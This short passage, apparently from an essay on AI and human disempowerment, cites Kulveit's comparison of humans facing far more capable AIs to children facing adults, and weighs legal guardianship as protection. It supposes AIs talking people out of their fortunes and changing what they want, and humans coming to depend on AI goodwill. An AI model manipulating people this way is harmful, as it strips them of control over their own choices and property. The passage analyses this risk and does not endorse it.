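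Legal protection for people who are easy to exploit can also take control away from them. Kulveit compares humans dealing with much more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with adults, who know more and can easily change what a child wants. The law protects children partly by restricting what they can agree to and letting adults manage their property. A similar system might stop AIs from talking people out of their fortunes, but someone would have to act as guardian. If only an AI could do that, human owners would again depend on its goodwill.
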